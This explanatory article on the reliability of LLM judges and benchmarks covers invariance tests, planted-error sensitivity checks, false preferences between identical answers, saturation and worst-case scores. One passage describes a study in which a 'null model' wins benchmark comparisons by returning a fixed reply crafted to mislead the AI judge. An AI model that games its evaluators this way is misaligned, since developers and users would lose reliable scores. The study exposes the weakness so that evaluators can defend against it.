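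The software has one language model write altered versions of saved answers and another check them. A person can then accept, edit or reject each version. It includes three kinds of invariance test:

- **Layout:** add or remove blank lines, insert runs of spaces within lines, or indent lines, without changing any words.
- **Paraphrase:** change the wording and sentence structure but keep the meaning and the facts.
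- **Length:** expand the answer with further explanation, or compress it.

It also grades exact copies to measure repeatability, and it can make answers worse on purpose to check that the judge notices.

Dev and colleagues tried the software on four AI judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The test items came from four benchmarks. Persuade consists of school essays marked from 1 to 6, HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether models help with harmful requests, and AgentHarm tests agents on harmful tasks with several steps. The changes to AgentHarm's transcripts were meant to alter the verdict. To limit costs, they used only ten source items from each of the first three benchmarks and 16 from AgentHarm. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges.

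| Change to the answer | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (range over three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter | 47.5% | Not reported | 72.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally lowered scores more than paraphrasing did. Scores on Persuade and HarmBench were lower after layout changes than after paraphrasing, but scores on FORTRESS were higher.

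The first row of the table weakens the conclusion further. On Persuade, the judges matched the expected mark on only 37.5% of exact copies, and they did better than that on two of the three layout changes. The low scores probably have more to do with the six-point scale than with layout, since a judge fails if its mark is one point off. The best evidence that layout changes do harm comes from HarmBench, where the judges did worse on all three than on exact copies.

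The scoring method also makes the result harder to interpret, because it compares each verdict with the expected label, not with the judge's own verdict on the original answer. A judge that makes the same mistake on the original and reformatted versions fails the test, even though the layout had no effect on it. The sample of ten items is also very small. If a judge is right on six of them, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

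Paraphrase has a further problem on Persuade, which assesses writing. A pupil's essay may well deserve a different mark after GPT-4o-mini has reworded it. The reviewers accepted all the altered answers on the three text benchmarks without edits. They had to correct 14 of the 16 AgentHarm transcripts that were supposed to contain violations, partly because GPT-4o's safety training tended to keep it from writing them. A team that uses the software should plan for this review, save the judge's original verdicts and use far more than ten items.

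Some studies look for length bias without editing any answers, by checking whether judges tend to choose the longer one. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length, with all 21 judges below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because the judges mostly agreed with the people whose votes make up MT-Bench, and those people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026, *JudgeSense*). A correlation on unedited answers also can't separate length from quality, because longer answers are sometimes better. Padding an answer with repetition and regrading it is a more direct test.

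### Rewording the judge's instruction

The judge also reads the instruction and the rubric, which two teams trying to measure the same thing will word differently. Yagubyan gave two judges a second version of the grading prompt on ten questions, with 20 trials for each. The most common verdict changed for several questions. But the second version also asked the judge to work step by step, so the procedure changed along with the wording.

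Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 AI judges from six providers. Their benchmark has 880 items in four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two answers. Each item comes with two instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. In one pair, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other asks whether it is "accurate", and both require a yes or no.

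The judge sees each instruction twice, which gives two kinds of agreement to compare:

cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of the same wording − agreement between the two wordings.

If a judge agrees with itself on 97% of exact repeats and 90% of reworded ones, rewording lowers agreement by 7 points. This subtraction can mislead when a judge is erratic. If agreement is 70% on exact repeats and 68% across wordings, the drop is only 2 points, but mainly because the judge's verdicts already varied so much without rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose self-agreement is below 0.90. When they ran a judge inside agent software instead of calling it directly, its self-agreement fell so far that rewording appeared to have less effect.

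Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for practical importance. Agreement fell most on coherence ratings, by about three times as much as on the next task. Coherence still had the largest loss after the researchers collapsed the ratings into two categories, so the five-point scale was not the only reason. Within a model family, larger judges were not reliably more stable.

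Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of this benchmark after discovering that one instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made a judge that answered both versions correctly appear to contradict itself. The correct answer also came first in every pair, so a judge that always chose A would have looked perfect. An automated audit now checks that both instructions in a pair use the same set of answers, that each answer means the same thing in both, that the vocabulary belongs to the task, and that the two are not near-duplicates. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that passing the audit doesn't prove that the two instructions require the same judgement.

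Reversing the order of a rubric's criteria or rewording them should also leave the score unchanged. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests both changes. Scores usually shifted more when the judge worked directly from the rubric text than under the paper's own method, which first converts the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusts the final scores statistically. Stable scores are not enough, because a judge that ignores its rubric will also produce them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing what the rubric asked for changed the verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

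### Changing what the tested model sees

Invariance tests on benchmark questions are older than those on judges. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as letter case, spacing and separators, and accuracy varied by as much as 76 points on some tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite this result as evidence of how unstable models could be. Models have improved much since then, but researchers still find effects large enough to matter when scores are close.

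Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, altered the questions in widely used benchmarks and tested two commercial and six open-weight models. The table shows some of their results on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, caused by the most damaging edit in a group, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level edits | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or new lines | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
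|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from the worst edit in its group, so a typical edit lowered the score less. Paraphrasing was mostly harmless, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have reworded awkward questions in the clear, standard language that models handle best. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering reduced its average loss from word-level edits only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

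Adding typos is a doubtful example of a change that should leave the score alone. By default, the software gives every word a 50% chance of being misspelled. The correct answer doesn't change, but a person would also find the question harder to read. A fall in accuracy may therefore show that the model reads misspelled text badly, without showing that its score on the clean questions was wrong.

#### Splitting the variance

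To summarize how much the edits matter, Romanou and colleagues divide the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts. If a model answers a question correctly on a share p of its versions, then

total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p).

The first part of the variance measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how often the model gets one version of a question right and another wrong. Suppose a model gets every version of 70 out of 100 questions right, every version of 10 wrong, and half the versions of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The second part is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is 31% of the total.

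The second part was about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These figures are upper limits on the effect of the edits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and so also counted any random changes in the model's answers.

This is compatible with Messing's finding that prompt wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variance on MMLU, because the two figures measure different things. Messing measured how much a wording raises or lowers the average over all questions. Romanou and colleagues counted every question whose result changed, even if as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A model can therefore be inconsistent on many individual questions and still have a stable overall score.

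#### Changes in ranking

A single edit altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or new lines disturbed the rankings most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. The 63% figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, which leaves the rank correlation at 0.94. Without repeat runs, it is impossible to say how many of those swaps would have happened with no edit.

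Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, produced more dramatic reversals by varying other settings too. They ran three small open models on five benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and unnecessary refusals. For each model, they combined four prompt templates, three sampling settings, three numbers of worked examples and up to two scoring methods, which gave 612 scores. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, each of the six possible rankings occurred under at least one combination of settings. For one pair of models on TruthfulQA, the model that scored higher in most combinations scored lower in 47.9% of them.

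Wording explains only part of this. When Li and colleagues scored TruthfulQA solely by the probabilities the models assigned to the listed answers, all 12 remaining combinations produced the same ranking. When they scored the models' written answers, up to 36.1% of combinations still disagreed with the majority. The sixth ranking on XSTest appeared only with the most random sampling setting. Their measure also counts every reversal, however narrow the margin, so it can't distinguish a near tie from a serious contradiction. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form suited to consumer hardware, so they are a poor guide to the leading models.

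Even so, a developer who chose the settings after seeing the scores could have ranked any of these models first on XSTest. Scores also depend on the evaluation software. Li and colleagues ran one model on nominally the same TruthfulQA test in three popular packages, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points because the packages compared different sets of candidate answers.

### A fault in the benchmark or a fact about the model?

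If a model's accuracy falls when someone rewords the questions, the benchmark may be flawed because it relies on one arbitrary wording. The model may also be less capable than its original score suggests, since users will word their requests in many ways. Researchers disagree about which explanation matters more, and some blame the program that marks the answers.

Jo and Wilson define a model's true performance on a question as its average over all the natural ways of asking it, so they count the effect of a particular wording as an error in the benchmark. But they also want evaluators to report how much results vary between wordings, because users can't see this from an average. Their measure is the mean distance between the result on each wording and the average for that question. If a model answers 15 of 20 wordings correctly, its average is 0.75. The correct answers are 0.25 away and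 the wrong ones 0.75 away, so the mean distance is 0.375, or 37.5 points. The measure was between 10 and 50 points for small open models, and between 0 and 30 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

The definition depends on which wordings count as natural. Prompts worded like exam questions and prompts worded like hurried text messages would give different averages, and neither average is correct for every purpose. A company should choose wordings that resemble what its users will type.

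Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent instability comes from crude marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The usual marking method compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when the model wrote out its answer and an LLM judge compared it with the key. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

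On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ordinary marking program could recognize equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the LLM judge's. On TruthfulQA, however, Li and colleagues found that the probability method gave the more stable ranking. No single marking method therefore removes the problem on every benchmark.

Better marking doesn't remove all the variation. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The result was the same on every template for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy still hardly changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that if an LLM judge replaces the marking program, someone has to test whether the judge's verdicts depend on wording.

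#### Does the problem disappear as models improve?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) propose that models become consistent on a task once they master it. They tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, running each example in 24 configurations that varied the wording, the worked examples, the temperature and irrelevant text in the prompt. They counted an example as robust only if the model gave equivalent answers in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. On IMDB, where models judge whether film reviews are positive, accuracy was 95% to 97%, and 81% to 94% of examples were robust. They conclude that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness, because robustness will improve along with performance.

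The relationship is strong, but part of it is unsurprising, because a model that always answers correctly must also be consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues try to allow for this by comparing each model with a random baseline. For a model with 96% accuracy, the baseline assumes a 96% chance of getting each question right in each configuration, so it would get only about 38% of questions right in all 24 configurations. Real models do much better. But a model that always answers the same 96 out of 100 questions correctly would also beat the baseline easily, so beating it shows mainly that some questions are harder than others.

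Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two open models from OpenAI differed in accuracy by only one point, but the larger was robust on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. A company choosing between two models with the same score therefore has a reason to test their consistency. The study included no closed models.

These findings are compatible with the large share of variance that Romanou and colleagues attribute to edits, even on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. When accuracy is 98%, the total variance is only about 0.02, so edits could account for most of it and still affect few questions. The share helps researchers explain why models get some questions right and others wrong, but users need the number of affected questions to know how often wording will cause trouble.

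A tester can often work out which explanation applies. The tester first saves the model's answers to every wording and has people mark a sample. If the differences between wordings disappear when people do the marking, the marking program caused them. If they remain, the tester runs each wording several times to see how much of the variation is random. Any average difference left after that is an effect of the wording. To support a claim about whether the model can do a task, the tester should average over wordings and include their variation in the margin of error. If the claim is about how the model will serve the public, the tester should report the variation as a result, because users need to know about it. Some evaluators also report the lowest score over a stated set of wordings.

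### Changes that make the task harder

An invariance test is valid only if a perfect evaluator, or a perfectly consistent model, would get the same score before and after the change. Many "robustness" benchmarks don't meet this condition. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents by altering the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps, or the descriptions of the tools. Each change removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant, or replaces something true with something false. The paper applies the resulting 12 types of change to 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks.

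All ten models that Xu and colleagues tested did worse on the altered tasks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which involves working with many software tools. The altered tasks could all still be solved, but they were often harder. When the researchers removed a figure needed to value a company, for example, the agent had to notice that it was missing and ask for it. The lower scores measure how well agents recover from bad information, so they aren't evidence that the original scores were unreliable.

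Adding irrelevant material comes closest to an invariance test, because it leaves the intended solution unchanged. But it also gives the agent more to read and more chances to follow the wrong lead. Before the company can treat a lower score as a failure of measurement, it has to decide whether to expect agents to do equally well with the extra material.

The results also show that consistency doesn't always follow performance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, 88.0, and the largest loss, at 46.6% of its score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 84.0 and lost only 4.4%. This doesn't refute Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who limit their claim to light edits that preserve meaning. But a team whose agent passes every rewording test still knows little about what the agent will do when a document is out of date or a tool description is wrong.

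## Checking that the score moves when quality changes

Suppose the company replaces its LLM judge with a one-line program that labels every answer safe. The program passes every repeat and invariance test, because its verdicts stay the same across repeats and changes of layout, length or wording. It also rates every chatbot 100% safe. Similarly, a judge that compares two answers could declare a tie every time, and swapping the answers wouldn't change the result.

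A program that marks every answer safe can score well even when compared with reference labels. If 470 of the company's 500 saved answers really are safe, the program is correct on 94% of them. The LLM judge that missed ten of the 30 unsafe answers is correct on 98%, which doesn't look much better. Cohen's kappa does reveal the problem, because the program's kappa is zero, but a sensitivity test, which deliberately changes the quality of the answers, is a more direct check.

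### Reversing verdicts and planting errors

The crudest sensitivity test changes the material being judged so that the correct verdict reverses, as RAND's software does with agent transcripts. In one pair built by Zhao and colleagues, both answers give the same evidence about the nationality of two film directors, but one concludes "yes" and the other "no". A judge that can't tell these answers apart is useless, but passing this test shows only that a judge notices a very large difference.

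Planted errors can be smaller and more varied. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes 120 otherwise correct solutions with one planted error each. Half contain a single wrong digit in an intermediate value, and half misstate a rule or formula without changing any digits. Each judge sees the flawed step and, separately, the original. A detection counts only if the judge flags the flawed step but not the original, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

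The company runs a similar test. It plants a violation in each of 100 answers, has experts confirm that the results are unsafe, and adds 200 answers that experts have verified as safe. The judge flags 60 of the 100 violations and 2 of the 200 safe answers:

- detection rate = 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.69
- false-alarm rate = 2 ÷ 200 = 0.01, with a 95% interval of about 0.003 to 0.036

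The difference between the two rates, 0.59, is the judge's sensitivity in the measurement sense. The judge misses violations far more often than it raises false alarms, so the reported 96% is probably too high. The company can use the two rates to correct it.

A test that plants errors in correct answers also needs to record how the system treated those answers before the damage. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a system that answers questions about a database and withholds answers with low confidence scores. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The system withheld 70% of the answers they made incomplete, but it had already withheld a third of the same answers before the damage. The fair measure uses only the 40 answers it would have shown undamaged, and it withheld 28 of those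 once they were incomplete.

### A ladder of rising quality

A tester can plant errors of several sizes to find how large a quality difference must be before the judge detects it. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, and a set of answers to each task ranging from meeting none of the requirements to meeting all five. Each answer kept everything in the answer ranked below it and met at least one more requirement, so the correct order was certain.

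When two answers differed by one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better one 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%. With a gap of five requirements, all three always chose correctly. Usami and colleagues define a judge's threshold as the smallest gap at which it chooses correctly at least 75% of the time. The threshold was one requirement for both Qwen judges and higher for Llama.

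The bottom rung of the ladder consisted of pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Qwen2.5-14B declared a winner in 99% of these comparisons and Llama in all of them, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-32B. Nearly all of Llama's choices followed the position of the answers. Without these pairs, Qwen2.5-14B would look like the best judge. A ladder that omits them can mislead because a judge that rarely or never declares a tie can look very sensitive.

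The type of damage also matters. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026), language models rated software after mild or severe damage to its documentation or its code. Their ratings fell clearly when the documentation was damaged, but much less when the code was. A test that used only documentation errors would have missed the models' weaker response to faulty code.

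### Identical and empty answers

A preference between two differently worded answers may reflect a difference in quality that the tester has overlooked, but a preference between two identical answers must be an error. Usami and colleagues call this error "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

The main experiment used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public set of questions with preferred and rejected answers. Seventeen items came from each of six subsets, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Each judge compared the preferred answer with an exact copy of itself, then with a rejected answer of similar length, in both orders. The neutral instruction was to choose the better answer, with a tie allowed if the two were substantially equivalent. The strict instruction was to choose an answer only if it had a material advantage, and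 otherwise to declare a tie.

Usami and colleagues set two pass marks in advance, both applied to 95% confidence bounds. The rate of false preferences between duplicates had to be below 5%, and the judge had to choose the preferred answer in at least 75% of comparisons, with ties counted as misses.

| Judge | Instruction | False preferences | Preferred answer chosen | Lower bound | Usefulness mark |
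|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Passed |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | Missed |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Passed |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | Missed |

All four combinations would have passed if the duplicate test had been the only check. The strict instruction made Qwen2.5-32B much less useful. Qwen3.6-35B missed the threshold by half a point, which means only that the experiment did not show it to be good enough.

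Finding no errors in 102 trials puts the upper bound on the error rate at 2.9%, not zero, because a judge with that rate would still get all 102 ties right 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes at least 59 duplicates with no errors, or 124 with two. When Usami and colleagues repeated the experiment with other judges, gpt-oss-120b made two errors in 102 trials under the neutral instruction. Its observed rate was only 2%, but the upper bound was 6%, too high to show a rate below 5%. Both new judges passed the usefulness mark under strict instructions, so such instructions don't always cause trouble.

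Over 204 comparisons, the strict instruction reduced Qwen2.5-32B's wrong choices from 35 to 16 but increased its ties from 1 to 67. If an unreadable verdict is as bad as a wrong choice, the strict instruction does less harm overall only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict instruction increased both ties and wrong choices.

A larger experiment tested Qwen3.5-35B on 485 other items from the same benchmark. The judge had no false preferences and passed both marks under both instructions. Under the strict instruction, it chose the preferred answer in 773 of 970 comparisons (80%). But it did so in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) on the subset that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, compared with 88% on the other subsets combined. The 154 comparisons cover 77 items in two orders, so they are not independent, and the benchmark's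 labels may not match what every user would prefer. Even so, a company that cares mainly about instruction-following would learn little from the overall pass.

Empty answers need a separate test. In the earlier ladder study, Llama-3.1-8B correctly tied all 40 pairs of identical text, but it declared a winner in all 80 comparisons between two blank answers. Pooling the results gives a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for identical text and 100% for blank answers. Filtering out blank answers before grading may fix the problem without changing the judge.

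### Fewer false preferences, less discrimination

Giving judges a stricter instruction is a common remedy for bias, and Zhao and colleagues measured its side effects. They first gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed citations. Under a plain instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86% of the time. Under the strictest instruction, it always declared a tie, which was the correct verdict.

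They then built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer as the instruction became stricter.

| Judge | Plain | Warned about citations | Told to ignore citations | Correctness first | Strictest |
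|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

Nearly all the lost decisions became ties. The last column is weak evidence of a side effect, because the strictest instruction requires the judge to declare a tie when answers differ only in the detail of their support. The "correctness first" column is stronger evidence, because the judge could use completeness of support as a tiebreaker, yet three of the five judges still lost at least a fifth of their correct decisions. On pairs where one answer was wrong, accuracy stayed at 93% or higher in the settings Zhao and colleagues report, so a test that only reverses verdicts could have missed the problem.

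A high rate of ties can therefore be good or bad. A tie is correct when the content is the same, and it may also be reasonable on a close call. In another set of 100 pairs with only slight differences, at least one person called a tie on 96. But when people consistently see a difference, a tie means the judge's result has lost that information.

The milder instructions can avoid this problem. On the close calls, GPT-5.5 chose the weaker answer with citations 50.5% of the time under the plain instruction and never after a simple warning. The same warning lowered the five judges' accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on the pairs with a clear gap. Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step method. The judge first converts both answers into standard records of their claims and support, without the citations, and then compares the records. This method chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100%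 of cases and still rated the pairs with identical content as ties. But it cost five to six times as much as a single call, and because the first step records any missing support, much of the judging may already happen there.

### A fixed reply that wins

A sensitivity test can also use an answer that deserves no credit. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every request. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

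The researchers had designed the text to mislead the judge, a version of GPT-4 from 2023. Simple fixed replies that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A benchmark can therefore correctly give a simple fixed reply a low score and still be open to manipulation. Testers need to try both simple replies and ones designed to mislead the judge, especially if developers will compete for a place on the leaderboard.

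### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Even if a judge gives better answers higher scores, a benchmark may be unable to distinguish two chatbots, because random error can obscure a small difference in quality. The smallest difference the benchmark can detect depends on both the random error in the scores and how much the judge's scores change when quality changes.

Suppose the company tests two chatbots on separate sets of 500 requests and each scores about 96%. By the formula for the smallest detectable change, the gap between their scores must reach about 2.4 points to exceed sampling error. The judge's scores show only 59% of any real gap, so the real gap must be at least 2.4 ÷ 0.59, or about 4.1 points. A real gap of that size would still be missed half the time, and it would have to be about 5.9 points to be detected 80% of the time. Giving both chatbots the same requests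 would usually make smaller gaps detectable, because a difficult request tends to lower both scores.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, directly measured the smallest difference between two models that a shortened benchmark can detect. Shortened benchmarks save money by using a small selection of the original questions. The paper counts a gap in accuracy on the full benchmark as detectable if the short version ranks the two models correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

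With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method of choosing the questions could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart. For models 2 points apart, the best methods were right no more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, many methods, including random selection, were right more than 90% of the time. Similar models are the hardest to rank. For 51% of the pairs of models with 8 billion parameters, a 25-question version was unlikely to preserve the order.

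### Why the strongest models become indistinguishable

More questions help only if some of them are hard enough. If every strong model answers the same 480 of 500 questions correctly, only the other 20 can separate them. A model that could also solve much harder problems gets no credit for it. Because of this ceiling effect, a benchmark can pass a sensitivity test on weak models and fail it on strong ones.

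The benchmark in *SimGuide* (2026) compares six methods of giving an AI agent information about a user's preferences before it makes a plan. Differences were significant in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, in three with GPT-4o, and in two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With four of the methods, Claude got a perfect score on most tasks, which left little room for one method to beat another.

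Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this problem in 60 language-model benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get a ratio R, then calculate

saturation index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. The study found high or very high saturation, an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. Saturation was not clearly different in benchmarks that kept their test questions private, but there were only four of these.

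The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top models score 96% and 94% on 2,500 questions, their formula treats the benchmark as having 50 questions and gives an index of 0.81. The ordinary standard error would give an index near zero, because 2,500 questions are enough to separate those scores. When they tried the ordinary calculation, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, though the order from least to most saturated changed little. Their index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

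The usual remedy is to write harder questions, but the way a model solves easy ones may also be informative. In one experiment, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used an LLM judge's comparisons of correct solutions by different models to predict how 16 models would do on harder tasks. The squared error was about a fifth of that from assuming that each new model matched the average of its predecessors. The method was less dependable over a longer period. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of ten tests on successive half-years of models, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. The method is weakest when the way models work changes suddenly, which may be when a company most needs a sensitive measurement.

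### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The company's detection rate of 0.60 comes from violations it planted, and several studies suggest that natural errors are harder for evaluators to detect. The database system that Venkat and Anjali audited withheld 70% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so its sensitivity to natural errors was only about 0.08. The planted errors came from the list of failures the system's checks were designed to catch, which probably explains much of the gap. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every automated peer-review system did worse on real mistakes in research papers than on contradictions inserted by a language model.

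Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, also found that AI judges graded whole solutions less accurately when real students wrote them. Four judges graded 224 mathematics answers by high-school students and 224 by language models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the imitations. The other three judges also did worse on the students' answers, though the difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 was only about 5 percentage points. Unclear marking rules can't explain the errors, because a second human grader never differed from the first by as much as two points on a sample of 50 student answers.

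Planted errors can look realistic and still differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of the artificial programs for students' work and rated the artificial errors as more plausible than the real ones. But the artificial errors were mostly tidy, textbook mistakes, while the students' errors were more varied and often fitted none of the main categories. The variety of planted errors may matter more than how obvious they are. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a test of LLM judges, rated 431 of its 2,092 planted errors as not subtle enough, but leaving them out changed no judge's result in any condition by more than 2.4 points.

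The company's detection rate can change with the mix of violations. Suppose it planted 50 blatant violations and 50 subtle ones, and the judge detected 48 of the blatant ones and 12 of the subtle ones, for an overall rate of 0.60. If nine in ten real violations are subtle, the detection rate in use would be 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.96, or about 0.31. The company should report the rate for each kind of violation and estimate how common each kind is among real answers.

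Natural violations from one source may not represent those from another either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers to adversarial requests. Earlier studies had reported close agreement between such judges and people, but here the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample contained only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the easy cases, so the result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary traffic.

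That kind of selection also prevents a tester from measuring the overall detection rate, because violations that the first judge missed never reach the human labellers. The company needs experts to label a random sample that includes answers its judge passed. If 6% of answers are unsafe, the experts would have to read nearly 1,700 to find 100 natural violations. A smaller sample can show which kinds of violation are common, so the company can plant more of those.

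## Reporting the worst case

After this testing, the company has many scores for the same chatbot. It could publish the average, but a customer may care more about how low the score can go. Some evaluators therefore report a worst-case score, which is the lowest over a stated set of conditions. The chatbot's lowest score might be 95% over five repeat gradings, 85% over twelve categories of hazard, and close to zero on requests that an attacker has searched for. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the report says whether it covers repetitions, wordings, subgroups, judges, or inputs found by deliberate search.

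### Measures of the worst case

| Measure | What varies | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum over wordings | Wording | Average the items for each wording, then take the lowest average |
| Item-by-item minimum | Wording | Take each item's lowest score over the wordings, then average the items |
| pass^k ("pass hat k") | Repeated attempts | Find the chance that all k attempts at an item succeed, then average the items |
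| Worst of k | Repeated attempts with graded scores | Take the lowest of k scores for each item, then average the items |
| Worst-subgroup accuracy | Type of user or request | Calculate accuracy for each subgroup, then take the lowest |
| Low percentile | Any of these | Find the score that a stated share of results, such as 10%, fall below |

The two measures for wordings can give very different results. Suppose the company's judge grades the 500 saved answers under five wordings of the rubric and finds 96.0%, 95.6%, 96.4%, 94.8% and 93.6% of them safe. The minimum over wordings is 93.6%. If each stricter wording rejects the same answers as the more lenient ones plus a few more, the percentage of answers that are safe under all five is also 93.6%. If no two wordings reject the same answer, that percentage is only 76.4%.

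In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took each model's lowest score on each request across different wordings. They collected ten paraphrases of each request in a small chatbot benchmark and compared the models' answers with those of a version of GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate averaged 29.2% across the original requests and their paraphrases, but it was 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best. The worst wording differed from model to model, and Cao and colleagues found no reliable way to predict it. The 9.4% is therefore the win rate for a user who happens to choose the worst wording every time.

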